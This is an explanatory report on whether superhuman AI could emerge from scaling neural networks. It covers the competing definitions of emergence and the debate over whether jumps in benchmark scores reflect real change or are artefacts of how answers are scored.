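# Superhuman machine intelligence: emergence from scaled neural networks and the limits of human cognition

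## Superhuman machine intelligence and the two claims about it

Superhuman machine intelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass people at most or all mental tasks. Computer programs already beat the best human players at chess, so the debate is about whether one system could surpass people at nearly everything, how that could happen, and how much warning there would be. Two claims are central to this debate. The first is that such intelligence could emerge from scaling up neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, perhaps with no sign of it in smaller networks. The second is that biology limits human cognition and that machines could exceed those limits.

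Sam Altman made an early version of the emergence claim in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written before the founding of OpenAI, the company he later led when it released ChatGPT. He argued that it is very possible that creativity and the rest of human intelligence are "an emergent property of a small number of algorithms" running with a lot of computing power. By "emergent" he meant, loosely, a complex whole that arises from simple parts; machine-learning researchers have since given the word narrower senses. He pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet produce wildly different capabilities, and that many respected researchers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, believed that in effect one algorithm lies behind all intelligence. He added that plain search, in which a program tries out huge numbers of possibilities, had worked better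 than expected once it had enough computing power.

If intelligence does arise in this way, outsiders will find progress hard to judge. Many people in 2015 thought superhuman AI was far off because machines were not yet creative. Altman replied that emergent behaviour is always hard to intuit: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." His chimpanzee comparison only weakly supports the idea that intelligence could emerge this way. A small change in a brain can accompany a large change in ability, but evolution made that change over millions of years, alongside language and culture, and a bigger program need not develop the same way. Altman himself presented the idea only as a possibility.

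### Neural networks and what it means to enlarge them

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights w and the offsets b are the network's parameters. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets their values. A computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers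 might learn to combine these into faces or objects, without anyone writing rules for either.

Researchers call the average error the loss. For a language model, a network that predicts text, the usual loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) A model that gave the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that word. The loss falls to about 0.69 at a probability of one half, and to zero at a probability of one.

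Loss is an average over a vast amount of text, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can multiply two long numbers or find the mistake in a proof. Researchers test such abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's loss can fall gradually while its score on some benchmark stays at zero or rises suddenly. Much of the disagreement over predicting large models comes from this difference in how the two measures change.

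"Making it larger" means increasing its scale, which covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. In the simplest design, every word passes through every parameter, so doubling both the parameters and the data takes about four times the compute. Adding parameters alone can be inefficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of possible routes beyond human-level AI, cites the language model Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained on too little data.

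Altman suggested the brain as a yardstick for hardware. In a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 2*, also from 2015, he assumed 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) firing an average of five times per second, or about 500 trillion signals per second, and invited readers to work out when computers could simulate that. On algorithms, he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had both exceeded his expectations. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, had been weaker, and he thought it was probably critical. Language models now begin with roughly this kind of training, on enormous quantities of raw text, so a good part of the later progress came from the area he had found weaker.

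That first stage is pre-training. Developers then add post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and computer code. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more compute with each use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. Genewein and colleagues add that the later training stages have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute use. Anyone who argues today that superhuman AI will come from "bigger networks" therefore has to mean bigger networks with this added training, and experiments that varied only size and data test only part of that argument.

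### Human level and beyond

Narrow superhuman ability means outperforming the best people in one domain. AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017, has this ability in chess. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), it learned only by playing against itself, without any human games, and after less than 24 hours of training on many processors it decisively beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. The essay, though sceptical that general AI will arrive soon, expresses great confidence that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before losing one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives AlphaFold as an example outside games. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists.

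Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but don't yet handle a broad enough range of tasks. Other definitions are stricter. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines "full" AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In this report, "human-level" means the median human level.

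Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no system could ever count as superhuman. A system that only matched human experts in every area would fall between AGI and ASI.

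Behind these informal definitions stands a formal one, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the sum runs over every computable environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. No computer can calculate this score exactly, and nobody can use it to rank real systems. The formula places intelligence on a continuum and does not single out the human level as a stopping point. It does not establish whether engineers can build machines much further up that continuum.

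In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023), is a computer emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because five hours would give it the equivalent of nearly six years of uninterrupted work. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. It suits problems that divide into parts. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

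A faster mind is not interchangeable with a larger number of minds. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one.

Bostrom's distinction affects what larger networks would have to achieve. Genewein and colleagues ask readers to picture millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even though no single system would be above human level. On that view, networks need only reach human level, and adding computers would then be enough to produce superintelligence. The view assumes that large groups of similar minds work well together, which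 Genewein and colleagues treat as an open question. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one commenter estimated that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, as the number of scientists grew. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The estimate is rough, but either explanation would limit what a billion extra researchers could add.

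### Three separable premises

The two claims at the start of this section rest on three premises, and people often cite evidence for one premise as if it supported another.

1. **Headroom:** human cognition has limits that machines need not share.
2. **Scaling:** enlarging neural networks, with the training that developers now add, carries them past those limits.
3. **Foresight:** researchers can foresee the crossing from the behaviour of smaller models.

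The claim about biology is the headroom premise. The emergence claim, in its strong form, combines the scaling premise with a denial of foresight.

Machines can have headroom above people even if scaling neural networks is not the way to reach it. Computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic without neural networks. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on fast search and on rules for judging positions that its engineers had largely written and tuned themselves. Someone could accept that machines have a great deal of headroom and still expect neural networks to stall before they surpass people, so that further progress would need a different method. Genewein and colleagues list such a change of method as a separate route to superintelligence. Headroom also varies by task, and there is none in noughts and crosses, which a careful adult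 already plays perfectly.

The two claims are also linked in the other direction, because a network that surpasses the best people in a domain proves that the domain had headroom. AlphaZero, which used a trained network to guide its search, did this for chess. Evidence for scaling is therefore also evidence for headroom, though the reverse is not true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses this link to argue that progress will probably not stop at the level of the most capable humans. Its argument rests partly on the strong correlation so far between compute and capability, so it is only as strong as the assumption that the correlation will continue.

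Even if the scaling premise is true, forecasters may not be able to predict when a model will overtake human experts. Suppose the best experts solve 35 per cent of the problems on a benchmark, and a laboratory trains four models, each ten times the size of the one before. If the models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, a forecaster who had seen the first three scores could extend the trend and predict that the fourth model would overtake the experts. If they score 0, 0, 0 and 40 per cent, the fourth model is just as good and the scaling premise is just as true, but the first three scores would have given the forecaster no basis for predicting the fourth.

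In 2015, Altman warned that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it could also be gradual. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, with gains that are "continuous and predictable". If so, each tenfold increase in resources yields the same gain in intelligence. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the sometimes unpredictable emergence of new capabilities among the difficulties of managing AI.

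These statements can all be true together. If a hundred abilities each appeared abruptly at a different model size, and those sizes were spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, the average over all hundred would climb as steadily as Altman's 2025 rule requires. A forecaster who knew that average exactly still could not tell which ability would appear next.

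## What it means to call an ability emergent

Altman's loose sense of "emergent" is only one of several in use. Machine-learning researchers apply the word to abilities that show up only in large models, and physicists and philosophers have used it in other ways for decades. Someone who calls a model's ability emergent may be making any of four claims:

1. **Untrained:** nobody designed the ability or explicitly trained the model for it.
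2. **Scale-dependent:** smaller models lack the ability and larger models have it.
3. **Unpredictable:** nobody could have foreseen the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.
4. **Compressed:** the system has become organised in such a way that a shorter, higher-level description predicts its behaviour, and the microscopic details no longer matter.

In machine learning, "emergent ability" without further qualification usually has the scale-dependent sense.

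### Untrained, scale-dependent and unpredictable abilities

If "untrained" only means that no one designed the ability, every ability of a neural network is untrained. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that language models learn during training that apples grow on trees, although nobody enters that fact.

"Not explicitly trained for" is narrower and harder to apply. A model trained only to predict text was never explicitly taught addition, but that text contained many worked sums. Outsiders usually cannot check how many, because they do not have the training data. A developer who rewards a model for correct mathematical answers during post-training has explicitly trained it in mathematics, so that skill no longer counts as untrained.

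*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the scale-dependent sense its standard definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Better training data may lower this threshold, so it is not fixed for a given ability.

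The definition does not mention suddenness. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five and gained through steady improvement. Taken literally, the definition would make those abilities emergent. Wei and colleagues did not intend this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes an online discussion of their paper in which they gave abilities that "arise smoothly" as examples of non-emergent abilities.

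Havlík, a philosopher, objects to this definition for a different reason. If researchers had only ever built very large networks, they would never have seen a small one fail, so they could not have called any ability emergent in this sense, even though the networks and their abilities would be exactly the same. He concludes that the definition describes graphs and misses what happens inside the network. He calls an ability emergent because it belongs to the whole network and to no single neuron, however gradually it arrived. But that is true of every ability a network has, so his definition doesn't help a forecaster decide which abilities to worry about.

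Wei and colleagues treat unpredictability as a consequence of scale-dependence, reasoning that smaller models lack the ability and "thus" nobody can predict it by extrapolating their performance. This follows only if the forecaster looks at nothing but the smaller models' flat scores. Those models' loss might have been falling all along, a possibility central to the dispute over scoring. Whether an ability is predictable depends on the forecaster's data and methods, so a better method can make it predictable without any change in the model.

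*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, distinguishes three meanings of prediction. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole from the parts and their interactions alone. Historical prediction means that somebody foresaw the property before its discovery. Dynamical prediction fails in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, shows that knowing the basic laws may not be enough for the first two kinds. Experimenters discovered it by accident, and according to the physicist Philip Anderson, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed. Most forecasts about neural networks instead extend a trend from one whole model to the next, without calculating anything from individual neurons.

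### More is different

The compressed sense of "emergent" goes back to Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected the "constructionist hypothesis" that a scientist who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other, so he did not regard psychology as applied biology.

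His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither orientation, as expected from the symmetry of the underlying laws. Phosphorus trifluoride is a similar but heavier pyramid, and nobody had observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, twists in one direction and never flips. It obeys the same symmetrical laws but has settled into an asymmetrical state. In very large collections of atoms, such settling can produce sharp phase transitions and properties like the rigidity of a crystal, which has no meaning for a single atom.

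Wei and colleagues trace their definition to Anderson's essay through the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who summarized the idea as quantitative changes that can bring about qualitative ones. Anderson was more cautious about extending the idea, allowing that there might be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biology and culture. Neural networks trained on human writing seem to belong with biology and culture.

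Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, try to say exactly what the physical idea would require of a language model. Their minimum is a coarse-graining, meaning a replacement of many microscopic quantities by a few averages, that still predicts what the system will do. A fluid is their standard case. Let x stand for the position and velocity of every molecule, F for the law that carries x forward by one moment, and φ for the averaging that turns x into density, pressure and the like. A higher-level theory G exists if, for the states that occur in practice,

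φ(F(x)) ≈ G(φ(x))

An engineer who averages first and then applies G gets nearly the same answer as one who tracks every molecule and averages at the end, but with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Beyond this minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

1. **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation, which permits a simpler description.
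2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation permits a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or more cheaply.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can compose a much larger set of patterns.
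5. **Generalisation:** the system can use what it gained from one task to solve different ones.

A jump in a test score does not by itself meet any of these. A computer program that works only once its last component is in place also goes from failure to success in one step, and Krakauer and colleagues deny that this makes the success emergent.

Some researchers distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by themselves. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond in bulk, although no designer or selection process aimed at that property. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes largely from the surroundings. Brains, economies and language models extract facts and rules from a rich environment, and training adjusts each of a language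 model's parameters individually.

Good performance is therefore weak evidence of emergence in a language model, because training may have built the ability piece by piece. In the extreme case, the model would store a separate internal detail for every external detail and compress nothing. The only way to find out is to examine the model's internals, and Krakauer and colleagues found suggestive but incomplete evidence of emergence there. For example, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, but another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

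### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers ask how the whole depends on its parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation", which means running the system step by step.

Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. These rules produce "gliders", patterns of five living cells that travel one cell diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off gliders. Bedau asks whether it will grow for ever, and knows of no way to find out except to play the game. It stops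 growing after 1,103 steps. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the game, so weak emergence in Bedau's sense does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, so whether it qualifies depends on the observer's expectations. He calls it strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a similar 1925 criterion from the philosopher C. D. Broad. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. Bedau finds a related notion of strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", since it gives the whole a causal power that does not come from its parts.

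Strong emergence has no role in explaining what models can do. A computer produces every output of a language model by doing arithmetic on known numbers, and anyone with enough time could deduce the output from those numbers. Whether a model could be conscious is a separate question from whether it can outperform people.

Weak emergence fits neural networks better. Havlík applies Bedau's definition to them and argues that nobody can work out what abilities a network will acquire except by training it. That may well be true, but a forecaster may still be able to predict the abilities, because Bedau's definition excludes only short derivations from the rules for the parts. Someone could train twenty small networks, notice a regularity and extend it to the twenty-first. Bedau himself allows for laws that people can find only by running many simulations.

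### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues grant that language models may have emergent capabilities, meaning particular skills, but deny that anyone has shown emergent intelligence in them. By intelligence they mean using compressed concepts to solve a broad range of problems, with small modifications from one problem to the next. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes how gravity, electrical force and sound all weaken with distance. A good mathematician does "more with less" by explaining more and more with a few ideas. A calculator, or even a huge collection of calculators, does "more with more", because every new function needs its own mechanism.

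They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. By trial and error, both species developed the same arrangement of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. People could also develop it within minutes of hearing an explanation, which the monkeys could not do. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown instruction reorganising a language model in this way. Language models do follow written instructions for tasks they have not seen before, as Wei and colleagues note, so the missing evidence concerns the internal change more than the behaviour.

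The best reply accepts the definition and applies it to people. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues that human expertise is itself mostly "more with more". It draws on a 1980 experiment in which volunteers read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that at full strength would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 volunteers found this solution without a hint that the story was relevant.

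Kilov argues that experts are not much more flexible. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting. Kilov also doubts that great scientists have a special gift for unifying ideas, and suggests that a few may succeed repeatedly by luck, just as a few people in a large crowd will toss mostly heads. (He estimates that about ten people in 10,000 would get 15 or more heads in 20 tosses. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument.) He argues that if people count as intelligent despite these limits, so should a machine made up of millions of narrow specialists.

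Kilov's evidence is strong against the idea that people routinely reason by elegant analogy, but weaker against the claim that they can. In another version of the tumour experiment, every volunteer who received the hint solved the problem, so a single sentence was enough to help them apply an idea from warfare to medicine. That is very close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by doing more with less. Kilov also accepts the inverse square law as a real case of emergent intelligence, so the two sides disagree mainly about how common such cases are.

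Kilov credits his opponents with suggesting measurements that could help: how much information a system uses, how many examples it needs, and how well it transfers an idea to a new task with little modification. In a decisive test, experimenters might teach the model an invented principle, absent from its training data, using a paragraph of explanation and one worked example. They would then set problems with the same structure in several unrelated subjects and count how many further examples the model needed in each. If it needed almost none after the first subject, and if disabling one internal representation ruined its performance in all of them, the model would be doing more with less. If each subject took as many examples as the first and relied on separate mechanisms, Krakauer and colleagues would be right about models. Giving people the same problems would show whether Kilov is right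 about them.

Neither position limits how well a machine could perform. Krakauer and colleagues expect many capabilities of language models to exceed human ones, as calculators have long done in arithmetic, and Kilov expects the same of his collection of specialists. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by results, so a machine could meet their definition by using more resources to do more, provided its methods also covered problems nobody had met before.

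### Four hard cases

The same system's ability can count as emergent in some of the four senses and not in others, and meeting any of them doesn't establish whether the ability appeared suddenly or whether it exceeds what people can do.

| Case | Untrained | Scale-dependent | Unpredictable | Compressed | Sudden | Above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of a simple gas | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Does not apply |
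| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | Yes, by design | No | Yes, in arithmetic |
| Chess program that improves smoothly past the champion | No | Only on a literal reading | No | Rating cannot show it | No | Yes |
| Ability that appears abruptly at a low level | Depends on the training | Yes, if it appears with size | Perhaps | Score cannot show it | Yes | No |

Fluid behaviour is one of the clearest cases of emergence in physics, and it involves no jump. A litre of gas has viscosity and three molecules do not, but no single added molecule turns the collection into a fluid. McKenzie, who defines emergence as a property of the whole that the parts lack, gives examples of both gradual and abrupt change. Glasses form by a smooth crossover as they cool, yet they have novel properties. Boiling changes density abruptly, but varying pressure and temperature along a suitable path can turn the same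 liquid into a gas without any abrupt change. He concludes that liquid and gas differ in degree, not in kind.

The calculator is a difficult case for the compressed sense, because its user can predict that 7 × 8 will give 56 without knowing a single voltage. Krakauer and colleagues admit that all engineered systems can be described at a higher level in this way, but they exclude calculators because engineers designed the behaviour. This adds part of the untrained sense to the compressed one. Chalmers had reached a similar conclusion about conventional computer programs, whose complexity comes from the way a programmer arranged them, whereas he saw neural networks as simple units combined in simple ways. A modern language model falls somewhere between the two, because its units and learning rule are simple but its parameters are learned from an enormously complicated body of text. The calculator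 also shows that a machine can be far above human level in a domain without the kind of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues require.

For the chess program, the Elo rating system allows an exact calculation. If the champion has a rating of R_c and the program one of R_p, the program's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_p)/400))

If a world champion is rated 2,850 and four successively larger versions of a program are rated 2,700, 2,800, 2,900 and 3,000, the versions' expected scores against the champion are about 30, 43, 57 and 70 per cent. The rating rises by 100 points each time, and the program becomes the favourite between the second version and the third. The smaller versions probably can't beat the champion in a long match and the larger ones probably can, so this ability meets Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence,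 read literally, even though anyone could have predicted it by extrapolating from the first two ratings.

Abrupt gains at a low level of ability are common in small systems. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes small models that abruptly learn words of several characters through smooth adjustments to their parameters. This change happens during training, without any increase in model size, so it is sudden but not scale-dependent. A network that has just begun to produce whole words is still far behind any literate adult. Even the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected start from random guessing, and the researchers count a model as having an ability once it does clearly better than chance. For example, one very large model rose above chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where earlier models had failed.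 That result alone does not show whether the model is better or worse than a human reader.

How suddenly an ability appears is independent of whether it is superhuman. If s(C) is a model's score after training compute C, and h is the score of the best people, suddenness depends on how steeply s rises over a narrow range of C, while the ability is superhuman whenever s(C) is greater than h. Comparing the model with weaker people lowers h, which can make the model count as superhuman without changing s.

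Critics and enthusiasts may disagree about whether an ability improved smoothly or appeared suddenly, but neither pattern is a reason to think that it will stop at human level or go past it. A jump produces a superhuman ability without warning only if it starts below h and ends above it, as in the earlier example, where four models scored 0, 0, 0 and 40 per cent and the best experts scored 35.

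## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

In 2022, the best-known example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly was adding two three-digit numbers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got such sums right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80 per cent. Researchers have argued ever since about whether results like this come from an abrupt change in the models or from the way people score the answers. If the scoring produced the jump, a forecaster using a better measure might have predicted it.

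### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues, whose definition of "emergent ability" became the usual one, collected dozens of such cases from published results. Their main examples came from five families of language models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score against its training compute, and the curves had a similar shape when they used the number of parameters instead. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which a model reads a few solved examples in its prompt (the text a user gives it) and must then solve a new one without further training.

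On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and LaMDA until about 10²³. On MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as mathematics, history and law, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Some techniques also helped only at large scale. For example, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ operations upwards.

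The earlier example of comparing a word's meaning in two sentences shows that experts can misread a flat score. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on that test, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM later beat chance without any such redesign, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

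Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote that a large model's loss over a broad range of text falls so regularly with scale that developers can plan investments around it, yet its score on one task may leap. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. A leap on one task can barely change the average loss, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. Models predict text one fragment, or token, at a time. If one token in 10,000 of the training text belonged to a sum, and a model went from a loss of 2.3 on those tokens to perfect prediction, its average loss would fall by only 0.00023, which is too little to notice on a graph.

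### How steady improvement can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, might hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to produce a long answer.

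Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford, turned the warning into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the assumption that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, the chance of getting a single token right is

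p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is about p(N)^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p(N)). The first of these is the exact-match score and the second is close to a measure called token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a model's output into the correct answer. Both describe the same outputs, but raising p to the power L bends the curve. For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

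| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected errors in a ten-token answer, but the exact-match score reaches only 11 per cent. Raising accuracy again to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors, and the score rises by 49 points. With α = −0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, three models that each had ten times the size of the one before, starting at an accuracy of 0.50, would have per-token accuracies of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.93. Their exact-match scores would be 0.1, 11 and 50 per cent.

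Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true score of 0.001 will get no answers right in about nine out of ten tests of 100 questions, so a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect, because a graph with only two large models doesn't show how scores change at the sizes in between.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's results on sums less surprising. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of digits correct. That is still a large improvement, but the smallest models would not have started from zero. In practice errors are not independent, since a mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is an approximation.

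They tested the explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, it improved gradually. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got answers completely right more often than chance. Longer answers lowered the exact-match score roughly as the formula predicts.

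They could not obtain most other models' outputs, so they turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores, and two of those, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps. Multiple-choice scoring gives full credit if a model puts its highest probability on the right option, so with two options, a shift in that probability from 49 to 51 per cent turns a wrong answer into a right one. BIG-Bench often applied several scores to one task, and the other scores mostly showed no jump, so the 92 per cent figure is unlikely to reflect only how often these two scores were used.

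The outputs of LaMDA were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump and applied the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. They also warned that with so many tasks, scores and model families to choose from, a few jumps might turn up by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still plenty.)

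Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a score that counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, and the larger networks suddenly appeared to gain the ability. Another family classified handwritten characters. It improved steadily on single characters but seemed to jump when it had to classify several correctly in a row.

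These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in the 2022 collection. The paper rejects that broader conclusion and says only that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

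### Objections to the mirage explanation

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He argued that people often want exactly the right answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) extend this argument in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, with the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so token edit distance records a small mistake, but the answer is off by 7,000.

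This objection is right about what users need. A bank cannot use a program that gets nine digits out of ten right, so for the bank the ability appears only when whole answers become reliable. But the objection does not refute the forecasting argument, because a score that is useless for judging answers can still help predict when they will become good. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that edit distance is a better measure of arithmetical skill.

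Wei also pointed to jumps that remain when a different score is used. When models converted English words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, their loss bent sharply at the model size where their other scores began to rise quickly. Loss improves continuously as a model assigns more probability to the correct answer, so exact-match scoring cannot explain that bend. A reported jump in French–English translation is weaker evidence, because it was measured with BLEU, a score based on matching runs of words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, even though the score seems gradual.

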